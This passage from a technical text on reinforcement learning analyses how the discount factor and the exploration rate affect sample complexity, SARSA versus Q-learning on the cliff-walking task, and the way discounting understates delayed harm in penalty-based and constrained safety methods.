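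To guarantee a policy loss of at most L in this way, the designer needs η = (1 − γ)L/2. Substituting this into the bound for Q-learning gives about 4|S||A|/((1 − γ)⁶L²) samples. For a fixed L, going from γ = 0.9 to 0.99 requires a million times as many samples. This is a worst-case guarantee, and methods whose policies are analyzed directly have better ones. Chen and colleagues prove that if the designer estimates the MDP and then solves it, the number of samples needed grows only with the third power of 1/(1 − γ), for policies as well as for values.

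The bound also measures the loss at the γ used for learning, which can make a large long-run loss look small. The agent with a discounted loss of 0.216 earns 880 less reward over 1,000 steps than it could.

### When a long horizon costs less

The worst-case formulas allow optimal values to range from 0 to 1/(1 − γ). In many problems all states have similar values, because the agent can soon get from a bad state to a good one. Wang, Blanchet and Glynn (2026), in *Optimal Sample Complexity of Stable Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, measure this with the span H, the difference between the highest and lowest optimal state values. They prove that a variant called variance-reduced Q-learning needs about this many samples, both for accurate Q-values and for a good policy:

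|S||A| H / ((1 − γ)² η²)

The variant works in stages. At the start of each stage, it uses a large batch of samples to evaluate a reference table. Later updates estimate only how the current table differs from it, which removes much of the noise. Since H is never more than 1/(1 − γ), the result is never worse than the third power.

In the 20-step walk, H is 8.8 at γ = 0.9, 18.2 at γ = 0.99 and 19.8 at γ = 0.999. It cannot exceed 20, because a 20-step walk loses at most 20 units of reward. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 therefore multiplies the formula's value by about 109 instead of 1,000.

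Learning can take even fewer samples if, under every policy, the state distribution becomes nearly independent of the starting state within a mixing time t_mix. An agent chooses by comparing the Q-values of actions in the same state, so adding the same constant to every Q-value doesn't change its choices. Wang and colleagues prove that learning the Q-values up to such a constant takes about |S||A|t_mix³/η² samples, whatever the discount factor.

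Devraj and Meyn had already used this idea in relative Q-learning, which subtracts a multiple of the table's average value from every target. In the rewarding loop, subtracting the current estimate V changes the target from 1 + γV to 1 + γV − V. At γ = 0.99, the estimate settles at 1/1.01, or about 0.99, instead of 100. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, reducing the error to 1% of its starting value takes about 43 updates instead of 4,600. With several states, all entries shift by the same amount, so their order stays the same.

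However, the saving carries over only partly to policies. Small errors in the estimated value differences between actions can cause a wrong choice at every step, and the resulting losses add up over the effective horizon. Wang and colleagues prove that learning a policy with a fixed discounted loss still requires a factor of 1/(1 − γ)² in general, even when every policy mixes quickly.

These results help least when a choice is irreversible. In the earlier example, an agent that takes the immediate 20 ends the episode and can't enter the loop worth 100. The terminal state has a value of zero, so H is as large as the effective horizon, which is 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. Knowing the table only up to a constant would not help either, because the agent has to learn how much better the loop is than an ending whose value is fixed at zero.

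## How the exploration rate shapes what is found and which path is learned

With a constant exploration rate ε, the agent will often visit every state and action infinitely many times, as the convergence theorems require, but a long sequence of specific actions can take far longer to occur than any realistic amount of training. The exploration rate also changes what SARSA learns, because its values account for the reward lost to the agent's own random moves.

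### A reward that random steps never reach

Suppose an agent starts at one end of a row of cells and has two actions. *Forward* moves it one cell along. *Back* returns it to the start and gives a reward of 0.1. Ten forward steps in a row earn a reward of 100 and return the agent to the start. At γ = 0.99, always going forward is worth about 955 and always going back is worth 10, so the distant reward is worth far more even after discounting.

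An agent whose table starts at zero soon collects the 0.1 reward and learns that *back* looks best in every cell it has visited. From then on, it goes forward only when it picks that action at random. At ε = 0.1, the probability of going forward is 0.05 per step, or 0.05¹⁰ for ten steps in a row.

| ε | Chance of going forward | Chance of ten forward steps in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 in 10 trillion |
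| 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 in a million |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 in 1,024 |

An agent that takes a million steps per second at ε = 0.1 would need about four months on average to collect the reward of 100 once, or about 137 years if the row had two more cells. Until the agent first collects that reward, neither γ nor the learning rate makes any difference.

Acting completely at random works much better here, but it also fails on longer chains. In the 20-step deep sea task from the first section, it has about a one-in-a-million chance of success.

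The small reward causes most of the difficulty in finding the distant one. Without it, all table entries stay at zero until the agent reaches the distant reward, which happens about once in 1,024 tries if the agent breaks ties at random. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin et al., 2018) describes a similar problem with no distracting reward, called a combination lock. At each step in the first half of an H-step episode, only one of A actions is correct, and any other loses the reward for the rest of the episode. Q-learning and SARSA, starting from a table of zeros, learn nothing until the agent happens to make all H/2 correct choices. This takes on the order of A^(H/2) episodes, or about a trillion with four actions and 20 correct choices.

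In *Space-sampled Value Decay*, Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026) point out that the small penalty for moving right in deep sea makes moving left look optimal everywhere until the agent has found the treasure. An ε-greedy agent that has learned to prefer left is far less likely to reach the treasure than a random one. With 20 steps and ε = 0.1, its chance per episode is about 10⁻²⁶.

### RiverSwim

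In these chains, a single wrong step wipes out all progress. A wrong step loses less progress in RiverSwim, a standard test problem that *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* (Strehl and Littman, 2008) used to compare exploration methods. RiverSwim has six states along a river that flows to the left. Swimming left always succeeds, and doing so in the leftmost state gives a reward of 5. Swimming right in the rightmost state gives a reward of 10,000. Every other reward is zero.

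In the version that Störck and colleagues use, swimming right moves the agent forward with probability 0.40 from the first state and 0.35 from the middle states. Otherwise the agent stays where it is or drifts back. An agent that always swims left earns 1,000 in a 200-step episode, which is less than a single reward at the right end.

If we take the chance of drifting back to be 0.05, the average time to reach the rightmost state from the leftmost is:

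| Behaviour | Average steps to reach the rightmost state |
|---|---|
| Always swim right | 16 |
| Choose at random | about 940 |
| Prefer left, with ε = 0.1 | about 450 million |

In a version with a stronger current, an agent that always swims right makes the trip in only about 22 steps on average (*On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*, 2023). But an ε-greedy agent rarely swims right twice in a row, and the current carries it back each time it stops.

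Even at γ = 0.5, always swimming right from the leftmost state is worth at least 11.6, while always swimming left is worth 10, so a short effective horizon is not the cause.

Slow updates are not the main cause either. Strehl and Littman report from earlier experiments that an ε-greedy agent failed to learn quickly on RiverSwim even though it kept a model of the MDP and could plan with it. In their own 5,000-step comparison, all four methods that deliberately sought out poorly known actions found the large reward.

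### When ε-greedy exploration is enough

Despite these failures, ε-greedy exploration works well on many problems. Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, set out to explain when. Their measure, the myopic exploration gap, describes how easily an agent can discover that its present greedy policy, the one that always takes the best-looking action, is not the best. In a tabular MDP with episodes of H steps, it is the largest value, over all alternative policies π′, of:

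[ V(π′) − V(greedy policy) ] / √c

V is the expected total reward of an episode, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. The number c measures how poorly the exploring agent covers the alternative. It is the smallest number, at least 1, such that whenever π′ or the greedy policy has probability p of taking some action in some state at some step, the exploring agent has probability at least p/c of doing the same.

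For the ten-step chain, the alternative is to go forward at every step. Doing so gains almost 1 on this scale, but the exploring agent completes all ten steps with probability 0.05¹⁰, so c is about 10¹³ and the gap is about 3 × 10⁻⁷.

Dann and colleagues prove that the number of episodes an agent spends with a poor greedy policy is at most proportional to 1/gap², apart from factors that depend on the MDP's size and the episode length. They also construct MDPs in which ε-greedy exploration needs a number of episodes proportional to 1/gap². For the chain, 1/gap² is about 10¹³, which agrees with the direct calculation. Their agent refits its table to all past data before each episode, so the bound does not include any delay due to the learning rate.

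The alternative policy only has to be better than the present one, so a problem is easy if the agent can reach an optimal policy through a series of improvements, each only a few actions away. Dann and colleagues illustrate this with a grid where the goal is 13 steps from the start and gives half or more of the total reward. In one version, a trail of small rewards of 1/(2H) leads to the goal, with one reward every B steps. In another, the trail leads into a far corner. The table shows 1/gap² for four actions and ε = 0.1, with B = 3 in the versions that have a trail.

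| Rewards | 1/gap² |
|---|---|
| Only at the goal | 3 × 10²¹ |
| Trail leading to the goal | at most 4 × 10⁷ |
| Trail leading away, once the agent follows it to the end | 3 × 10²¹ |

The misleading trail produces a policy that looks short-sighted. The agent collects small rewards it can find one at a time, and misses a larger one that it could find only by changing more than one of its actions.

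The gap is also large when actions have little effect on the next state, because every policy visits mostly the same states. If actions have no effect on the next state, the gap is at least √(ε/A) times the loss of the greedy policy. With four actions and ε = 0.1, 1/gap² is at most 40 divided by the square of that loss, regardless of episode length.

The gap does not capture the effect of the table's starting values. Dann and colleagues show how much these can matter in a tree with H levels, where the agent turns left or right at each level and a single leaf gives a reward of 1. If the table starts at zero, the number of episodes the agent needs grows exponentially with H. They then move the reward, giving 1 for the correct first turn and −1 for leaving the correct path later. Every complete route has the same total reward as before, so the gap is unchanged. But with a table of zeros, the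 agent now learns the path in about H/ε episodes, because each wrong turn lowers an entry to −1 and the agent then prefers the untried turn, which is still at zero. If the table starts at −1 instead, the agent needs at least 2^(H−2) episodes. For H = 20 and ε = 0.1, the agent needs roughly 200 episodes with a table of zeros and at least 260,000 with a table of −1s.

### Optimism about untried actions

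The zeros in the second version of the tree are optimistic because no untried action can turn out better than zero. Optimistic exploration deliberately keeps estimates high for actions the agent has rarely tried, and the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate. It can then plan a sequence of steps toward something unknown, whereas an ε-greedy agent decides separately at each step whether to deviate.

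Jin and colleagues turned this into a version of Q-learning with a guarantee. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, episodes last H steps without discounting, and the agent keeps a separate table for each step of the episode. Every entry starts at H, the highest return possible. On the t-th visit to an entry, the update is:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + V(s′) + b ]

Here V(s′) is the largest entry for the next state at the next step, capped at H. The last term is the bonus:

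b = constant × √(H³ι/t), where ι = log(SAT/p)

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, T is the total number of training steps, and p is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails. The bonus shrinks as 1/√t, like the error of an average of t measurements. The factor H³ appears because values can be as large as H and the learning rate puts most of the weight on roughly the last t/H visits. An average of t/H values of size H has an error of about H/√(t/H), which equals √(H³/t).

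Jin and colleagues use a learning rate of (H + 1)/(H + t), which closely resembles the rescaled rate 1/(1 + (1 − γ)t), with H in place of the effective horizon. They chose it for the same reason, to avoid the exponential delay that 1/t causes.

With this bonus, the total reward the agent loses during training, compared with an optimal policy, is at most proportional to √(H⁴SATι). No method can do better than √(H²SAT) in general. A more complicated bonus, based on how much the next state's value has varied so far, reduces H⁴ to H³ in long runs.

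For the combination lock with H = 100, four actions and ten states, ε-greedy Q-learning needs about 4⁵⁰ ≈ 10³⁰ episodes. The optimistic version needs at most about 10¹² to bring the average loss down to a tenth of the optimal return, if the bound's unspecified constant is 1. That is still impractical, but the bound holds for any MDP of this size and grows with a power of H instead of exponentially.

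The theorem's bonus is very conservative. With H = 20, 21 states, two actions, a million steps, p = 0.01 and a constant of 1, it starts at 421 and stays above the highest possible return for about the first 440 visits. Bonuses tuned by experiment are much smaller. On RiverSwim, Strehl and Littman's bonus method worked best with a bonus of 0.4 times the largest reward, divided by √t.

Later work has refined the idea. *Provably Efficient and Agile Randomized Q-Learning* (2025) describes methods that draw the learning rate at random instead of adding a bonus. It also describes regret bounds that grow only logarithmically with T when every suboptimal action is worse than the best one by at least some fixed amount. Störck and colleagues renew optimism during training by repeatedly picking random states and pulling their values toward a high baseline. A neural-network version reliably solved the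 50-step deep sea problem and sometimes solved the 70-step one.

Optimism makes training more dangerous if the MDP contains error states. Every untried action starts with the highest possible value, so the agent will try even those that lead straight into an error state. The guarantee limits lost reward but not the number of accidents. In a simulator, accidents only waste time, but on a real machine the designer would have to rule out the actions that cause them beforehand.

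### Walking beside a cliff

Exploration also affects an agent that already knows where the reward is. The best-known example is the cliff-walking task in Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent moves on a grid four cells high and twelve wide, starting in the bottom left corner and aiming for the bottom right. The ten cells between them are a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1. Stepping off the cliff gives a reward of −100 and sends the agent back to the start without ending the episode. Rewards are not discounted.

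The shortest path goes up one cell, along the edge and down to the goal in 13 steps, for a return of −13. Q-learning learns this path. SARSA with a constant ε learns the values of the ε-greedy policy itself (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026) and settles on a longer path through the upper part of the grid.

With four actions and ε = 0.1, each particular wrong action has a probability of 0.1/4 = 0.025. An agent on the edge takes at least ten steps directly above the cliff, and each of them has a 2.5% chance of being a step down. The chance of at least one fall is:

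1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 0.22

One row higher, the agent falls only if it takes two consecutive wrong steps down. The chance of that is 0.025² per step, or about 0.6% over ten steps.

The next table gives the average return per episode for three paths at different exploration rates, calculated from the transition probabilities. The figures include the risk, shared by all three paths, of stepping right from the start cell and off the cliff.

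| Path | Return, ε = 0 | Return, ε = 0.01 | Return, ε = 0.1 | Falls per 100 episodes, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the edge | −13 | −16.1 | about −50 | about 33 |
| One row higher | −15 | −15.5 | about −21 | about 4 |
| Along the top | −17 | −17.4 | about −22 | about 3 |

At ε = 0.1, an agent that has learned the optimal path does less than half as well during training as one that has learned a longer path. Sutton and Barto found the same order in their experiment, where Q-learning learned the values of the optimal policy but had a worse return per episode than SARSA.

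Other experiments produced similar paths. In *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023), which uses ε = 0.3, Q-learning moves directly above the cliff and SARSA keeps a safe distance. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) uses ε = 0.1 and finds that Expected SARSA, which averages over the possible next actions instead of using the one the agent takes, quickly learns to avoid the edge.

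### Caution is not short-sightedness

SARSA's detour one row above the edge path always adds two steps, but the agent accepts them to avoid likely penalties later, so the detour doesn't show that it undervalues the distant goal. At ε = 0.1, penalties from falls average about 33 per episode on the edge path and about 4 on the detour. An agent that counted only near-term reward would have no reason to take the detour.

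The detour is also the right choice for an agent that moves at random 10% of the time. Based on the table, the two lower paths have the same return when ε is about 0.0075, and the detour is better than the edge only above that rate. If ε decays to zero slowly enough, SARSA's values approach the optimal ones and the agent also switches to the edge.

SARSA's caution depends on the reward. If the penalty for falling were small, the extra steps on the safer path would reduce the return more than the falls they prevent, and SARSA would also learn the path along the edge. It maximises expected return for an agent that makes mistakes, and doesn't limit the probability of entering an error state.

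### Exploration as extra discounting

The same mechanism can, however, make SARSA give up a distant goal that is worth having. Suppose that at every step there is a chance h that a random move ends the episode with no further reward. The value of a state is then:

V = r + γ [ (1 − h) V′ + h × 0 ] = r + γ(1 − h) V′

V′ is the value of the next state if the agent survives. The equation is the ordinary one for a learner with discount factor γ(1 − h). We can also derive this discount factor from the agent's chance of surviving k steps, which is (1 − h)ᵏ, so a reward k steps away has weight γᵏ(1 − h)ᵏ.

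At γ = 0.99, even a small h shortens the horizon considerably:

| Chance of ruin per step, h | γ(1 − h) | Effective horizon (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.989 | 91 |
| 0.01 | 0.980 | 50 |
| 0.025 | 0.965 | 29 |
| 0.05 | 0.941 | 17 |

If one wrong action is fatal, the last two rows correspond to ε = 0.1 with four actions and with two actions. If ruin also carries an immediate penalty, each exposed step lowers the agent's value by a further h times that penalty.

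The equivalence is exact only if the risk is the same everywhere. In the cliff grid, the agent can choose a less risky path, so exploration changes the values of some routes far more than others. A lower γ would discount all routes alike and not produce the detour.

The warehouse cart from the first section shows the harmful case. Suppose its corridor has 32 cells instead of two and there is no discounting. At ε = 0.1, the cart continues with probability 0.95 in each cell and otherwise stops, which ends the episode. SARSA's value for the far parcel is therefore 10 × 0.95³² = 1.94. The near parcel is worth 2, so the cart takes the near one. A learner with γ = 0.95 that never explored would compute the same value for the far parcel.

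Whether this is short-horizon bias depends on how the designer will use the policy. If the cart keeps exploring at ε = 0.1 after release, the near parcel is the better choice. If exploration stops at release, the cart gets 2 in every episode when it could get 10. Q-learning trained on the same experience converges to a value of 10 for the far parcel, and a cart that acts greedily on those estimates reaches it.

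Lowering ε eventually corrects SARSA's choice, but this may take a long time. At ε = 0.05, the far parcel is worth 4.4 and the cart should switch. Until its value estimates reflect this, it enters the corridor in only one episode out of 40 and reaches the end in fewer than half of those. It therefore collects the far parcel about once in 90 episodes, and the reward's effect on the estimates has to spread back through 32 cells. If exploration fades faster than the estimates recover, training can end with the cart still avoiding the corridor because of a risk that no longer exists.

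When the distant reward is also hard to find, a higher ε makes the agent more likely to reach it but lowers the value that SARSA assigns to it. In the ten-step chain, raising ε from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the agent about ten million times as likely to reach the reward through exploration alone. But an agent trying to go forward then completes the ten steps only 5.6% of the time, compared with 60% at ε = 0.1.

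### Safety during training and after release

The comparison between the two methods on the cliff depends on when the agent's random moves stop.

During training, SARSA is safer once its values have settled, with about 4 falls per 100 episodes against 33 for Q-learning. Before that, both methods have to learn about the cliff by falling off it. SARSA's advantage matters if training takes place on real equipment, but not in a simulator, where falls are harmless.

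If exploration stops completely at release and nothing else in the grid is random, neither agent falls, and Q-learning's path is better by 2 or 4 units per episode. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* notes that people often train Q-learning with random moves and then evaluate it without them.

If a little randomness remains, the edge becomes dangerous again. With 1% random moves, an agent that walks along the edge falls about 28 times in 1,000 episodes. An agent that walks one row higher falls about 3 times, nearly always from the start cell. A policy that looks safe when tested without random moves can therefore still cause regular accidents in use.

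*FlapAI Bird* (2020) found a similar effect in the video game Flappy Bird, where a bird flies through gaps between pipes. Q-learning agents flew very close to the pipes, and their highest score was 1,896 at ε = 0 but 1,125 at ε = 0.1. SARSA agents kept nearer the middle of the gap, and ε affected them less. A highest score depends heavily on luck, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but its direction matches the cliff example.

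Lowering ε during training reduces the losses for both methods. In cliff-walking experiments, *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) compared a constant ε of 0.1 with a rate of 1/√n, where n counts the visits to a state. All the Q-learning variants tested earned more reward with the decaying rate. But once ε drops below about 0.0075, the path along the edge becomes the better one for SARSA too, and the agent no longer keeps the distance from the cliff that would have protected it from any randomness after release.

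A designer who expects 1% random moves in use can keep ε at 1% while SARSA learns, or make those moves part of the MDP by having the environment sometimes replace the agent's action. Q-learning then accounts for them, because it leaves out only its own exploration. Albelaihi and Altahhan (2026), in *Q(γ_H)*, tested both methods on a slippery version of the cliff, where the agent slips with probability 0.10. Over the last 50 of 200 episodes, Q-learning took 27.8 steps per episode and SARSA 27.6, compared with 24.3 and 25.1 on the ordinary cliff. These step counts don't show which method was safer. That would require counting falls, because a fall lowers the reward by 100 but adds only a few steps to an episode.

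## Harm that comes late, and why discounting hides it

Agents fell off the cliff because of their own random moves, but an agent that never explores and knows every value exactly can still cause harm. Discounting shrinks a late penalty just as much as a late reward, so a harmful action is optimal if its discounted penalty is smaller than its gain.

### A cost 50 steps away

Suppose an action gives an immediate reward of 1 and leads to a penalty of 100 after 50 steps, while declining it gives a reward of 0. The return from taking the action is 1 − 100γ⁵⁰.

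| γ | Discounted cost | Return from accepting | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.48 | accept |
| 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.10 | accept |
| 0.92 | 1.55 | −0.55 | decline |
| 0.95 | 7.69 | −6.69 | decline |
| 0.99 | 60.5 | −59.5 | decline |

The agent's choice changes at γ = 0.01^(1/50), or about 0.912. This is the formula from the stay-or-walk problem, with the gain in place of the small reward and the penalty in place of the large one. At this γ, the effective horizon is about 11.4 steps, and a penalty 50 steps away offsets the gain only because it is 100 times as large.

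If the harm comes D steps later, the agent accepts up to γ^−D units of harm for each unit of immediate gain:

| Delay (steps) | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.01 |
| 50 | 194 | 13 | 1.7 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 38,000 | 169 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 500 | 8 × 10²² | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 152 | 1.6 |

For any fixed γ below 1, there is no limit to the harm an agent will accept if the delay is long enough.

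Discounting can also make a harm worth preventing only after it is too late to prevent it. Suppose the agent can cancel the cost of 100 by paying a fee of 10 by some deadline. A later fee is discounted more, so the agent waits until the deadline. At γ = 0.9, it then pays if the harm is at most 21 steps away, since the discounted cost at 21 steps is 10.9. If the harm is 22 or more steps away, the discounted cost is less than the fee and the agent does not pay.

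### A small chance of ruin at every step

Now suppose a machine can run safely and earn 1 per step, or run fast and earn 1.1. Running fast carries a 1% chance per step of a permanent shutdown, after which the reward is zero. The value V of always running fast satisfies V = 1.1 + 0.99γV, so:

V = 1.1/(1 − 0.99γ)

At γ = 0.9, the expected discounted return is 10.09 for running fast and 10 for running safely, so running fast is optimal. At γ = 0.99, the returns are 55 and 100, so running safely is optimal. The fast machine has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000 steps. Without discounting, its average total reward over that period is 110, compared with 1,000 for the safe machine.

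For a bonus b on top of the safe reward of 1 and a hazard h per step, running fast is optimal when (1 + b)/(1 − γ(1 − h)) is greater than 1/(1 − γ). Rearranging gives:

h < b(1 − γ)/γ = b/(N − 1), where N is the effective horizon

An agent with ten times the effective horizon tolerates roughly a tenth of the hazard. For a bonus of 0.1:

| γ | Largest tolerated hazard per step | Chance of shutdown within 1,000 steps at that hazard |
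|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1% | 99.999% |
| 0.99 | 0.10% | 64% |
| 0.999 | 0.010% | 9.5% |
| 0.9999 | 0.0010% | 1.0% |

If the designer only wants to maximize reward over 1,000 steps, running fast is worthwhile up to a hazard of about 0.019%. Because of short-horizon bias, an agent with γ = 0.99 runs fast at hazards up to about five times that level. At γ = 0.999, the agent's threshold is slightly lower than the one that maximizes reward, but its policy can still carry a shutdown risk of up to 9.5%. If a shutdown injures someone, that policy is unsafe even though it isn't short-sighted.

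### Whether a larger penalty helps

The obvious remedy is to add a penalty C for shutting down. If the agent pays it on the step when the shutdown happens, the largest tolerated hazard becomes:

b/(N − 1 + C)

A penalty of C therefore has the same effect as lengthening the effective horizon by C steps. At γ = 0.9, any penalty above 1 makes the agent reject the 1% hazard. The penalty must be about 9,900 to make the agent reject every hazard that would bring the shutdown risk over 1,000 steps above 1%.

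A penalty works much less well when the ruin comes late. Suppose that running fast has a 1% chance of causing a fault that nobody can repair, and that the machine then earns 1 per step for 50 more steps before it shuts down. The delay multiplies the hazard that the agent tolerates by 1/γ⁵⁰, which is 194 at γ = 0.9. Without a penalty, the agent runs fast even if a fault is certain. To make it reject the 1% hazard, the penalty has to exceed about 1,930 instead of 1, and with a delay of 100 steps it has to exceed about 376,000. A designer who relies on a penalty therefore has to know the delay accurately, because a modest error in it changes the required penalty by a large factor.

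A tabular agent also has to experience the harm before the penalty can affect its table. With a hazard of 0.01% per step, the first shutdown comes after 10,000 fast steps on average. Until then, running fast looks better, however large the penalty is.

Experiments with neural networks show that a larger penalty can make agents safer but worsen their performance. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) trained simulated vehicles to follow paths that deliberately left the safe region, and tested each method over 10,000 episodes. On a lane-keeping task, agents with a low penalty stayed safe in 1.8% of episodes and agents with a high penalty in all of them, but the typical sideways error rose from 0.53 to 1.11 metres. On a quadrotor task, the high penalty raised the share of safe episodes from 47.3% to 99.9%, leaving about ten unsafe episodes.

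### Keeping risk apart from reward

Geibel and Wysotzki avoid choosing a penalty by learning the risk separately. They give the agent a second signal, which is 1 when an episode reaches an error state and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the expected sum of this signal equals the probability of ever reaching an error state. The agent can therefore learn this probability in a second table, with the same kind of update it uses for reward.

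The agent chooses the action with the highest score:

score = ξ × discounted reward − risk

Training starts with the weight ξ set to 0, so that only risk matters. This stage shows whether any policy can meet the designer's risk limit. The algorithm then raises ξ in steps until the risk in some relevant state exceeds that limit.

Learning may not converge when the reward is discounted but the risk is not. Suppose a machine needs a repair that costs 5, and each step of delay carries a 1% chance of an explosion. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9 and ξ be 0.1.

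- Repairing now has a score of −0.1 × 5 = −0.5.
- Waiting one step and then repairing has a score of −0.1 × 0.9 × 0.99 × 5 − 0.01, or about −0.456.
- Waiting forever has a score of −1, because the explosion is then certain.

If the table's values are based on the agent repairing at the next step, waiting looks better. As the agent keeps waiting, its estimate of the risk rises towards 1 and repairing looks better. But once the agent repairs, waiting one more step looks better again. Neither policy is stable, so the estimates can oscillate. The general reason, given by Geibel and Wysotzki, is that when the discount factors differ, the best policy for the weighted score may take different actions in the same state.

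They suggest discounting the risk at the same rate as the reward. The score is then an ordinary discounted return with a fixed penalty of 1/ξ for entering an error state, so learning converges in a finite MDP. In the repair example, however, it converges to the wrong policy. The discounted risk of waiting forever is 0.01/(1 − 0.9 × 0.99), or about 0.092, which gives waiting a score of −0.092. Waiting therefore scores higher than repairing, even though the machine is certain to explode eventually.

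Geibel and Wysotzki acknowledge that discounted risk underestimates the true risk. They propose using the discounted estimate for learning and the undiscounted one to decide when to stop raising ξ. This works in the example. Once ξ exceeds about 0.018, waiting becomes the better choice and the true risk jumps from 0 to 1, so the algorithm would go back to the last value of ξ at which the agent still repaired.

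In tasks that never end, undiscounted risk can't distinguish a small constant hazard from a large one. A policy with a hazard of 1% per step and one with a hazard of 0.0001% both eventually reach an error state, so both have a risk of 1. Geibel and Wysotzki say that giving more weight to nearby errors can be more natural in such tasks. Another option is to use the probability of an accident within the target horizon, but the table then needs a separate entry for each number of remaining steps.

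The method was tested on a six-by-six grid with error states along two edges and two goals, one of them next to the error states. Each move went in a wrong direction with probability 0.21, γ was 0.9, and the risk limit was 0.13. The policy with the most reward had a mean value of 0.46 but exceeded the limit in two non-error states. The policy with the least risk met the limit in every non-error state, with a mean value of 0.442. The algorithm stopped at ξ = 0.64 with a policy between these two that also met the limit. Learning settled because the learning rate fell to zero. Discounting the risk gave the same policy, but the grid is a weak test of discounted risk because its error states are never more than a few steps away.

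In a second experiment, the agent controlled the outflow of a chemical tank for 16 steps, few enough that neither reward nor risk needed discounting. It had to keep the outflow close to a set value and the tank level within bounds. When it was allowed a 10% probability of failure, its squared error was 0.020, compared with 0.048 for an earlier optimisation method. The agent could observe the tank level as it changed, while the earlier method fixed all its actions in advance. When the agent also had to control the concentrations of two substances, it could not get the risk below 6.2%.

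Separate discounting can also help when an agent has to reach a goal. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (2021) discounts an agent's costs but not its probability of reaching a target. The agent can then take a long route when that keeps its costs lowest. If the probability is also discounted, arriving late counts as partly failing to arrive, which favours short routes.

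### Limits on discounted cost

Constrained MDPs are a more common way to separate safety from reward. The agent maximises its discounted reward while keeping the expected discounted sum of a separate cost below a limit d. If the cost is 1 when the agent first enters an error state and 0 otherwise, this expected sum is E[γ^τ], where τ is the step of that first entry.

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, connect this sum to the chance of an accident. Let P(k) be the probability of an accident by step k. Then:

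expected discounted cost = (1 − γ) × [ P(0) + γP(1) + γ²P(2) + … ]

An accident at step τ counts in P(τ) and every later term, and the weights of those terms add up to γ^τ. The discounted cost is therefore an average of accident probabilities over different horizons, with most of the weight on short ones. Wagener and colleagues' algorithm hands control to a backup policy when an action looks too risky. Its safety guarantee uses this average, so it does not directly limit the chance of an accident by a particular late step.

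We can derive such a limit from the discounted cost. Every accident by step T adds at least γ^T to the cost, so:

chance of an accident by step T ≤ d/γ^T

The next table shows how strict the cost limit must be to guarantee an accident risk of at most 1% by step 1,000. The last column gives the discounted cost of a policy with a 1% hazard per step, which has a 99.996% chance of an accident by step 1,000.

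| γ | Cost limit that guarantees at most 1% | Discounted cost of a 1% hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0.092 |
| 0.99 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.0037 | 0.91 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0090 | 0.99 |

At γ = 0.9, a designer who sets a cost limit of 0.1 and reads it as a 10% accident risk would accept a policy that is almost certain to fail, if the failure comes late enough. When the effective horizon is as long as the target horizon, the discounted cost and the actual accident probability differ by at most a factor of about 2.7.

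*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a similar correction for a cost that counts every unsafe step. To keep the chance of any unsafe step up to step T at most δ, the method assigns a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1) to each unsafe step and −δ/(T + 1) to each safe one, and requires the expected total to be at most zero. Without discounting, this keeps the expected number of unsafe steps at most δ, so the chance of any unsafe step is also at most δ. With discounting, that chance can exceed δ by an amount on the order of δT(1 − γ). By the paper's correction factor, it can reach 1.7δ at γ = 0.999 and T = 1,000. A stricter cost removes the excess but makes the agent more cautious. Even then, a policy can meet the safety target and still violate the cost limit if it rarely becomes unsafe but stays unsafe for many steps.

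Even when γ is high, a limit on discounted cost does not guarantee the same limit on the chance of failure. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, argue that it does limit the chance of a violation within a fixed number of steps if γ is close enough to 1. Their proof relies on costs after that period to make up for the discounting within it. A failure that happens once and ends the episode has no later costs, so the argument fails for every γ below 1. The gap can be small over short periods, such as the 72 hours that their patient records cover at most, in four-hour steps. With γ = 0.99, a 5% limit would allow a 6% chance of a one-off failure at the end of those 18 steps, and over 1,000 steps it would allow a failure that was certain to happen.

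A designer might set d by converting an acceptable rate of violations into a discounted cost. At γ = 0.99, allowing violations on 10% of steps gives a limit of 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. But a policy that causes no violations in the first 230 steps and one at every step after that has a discounted cost of 9.9. It meets the limit while violating the constraint on 77% of the first 1,000 steps.

Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, object that the usual limit applies to an average over starting states, so an agent can be very unsafe from some of them if it is safe from the rest. They apply the limit separately to each starting state from which some policy can meet it. This removes the averaging over states, but the cost from each state is still discounted.

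Limiting the probability of a high cost, instead of the expected cost, does not help either if the costs are discounted. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) requires the discounted cost of a run to stay within a budget with a chosen probability. At γ = 0.99, a failure with a cost of 1 at step 230 adds only 0.099 to the discounted cost. If the budget is 0.1 and there are no other costs, a policy that fails at that step in every run meets the requirement with probability 1.

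### Discounted safety values

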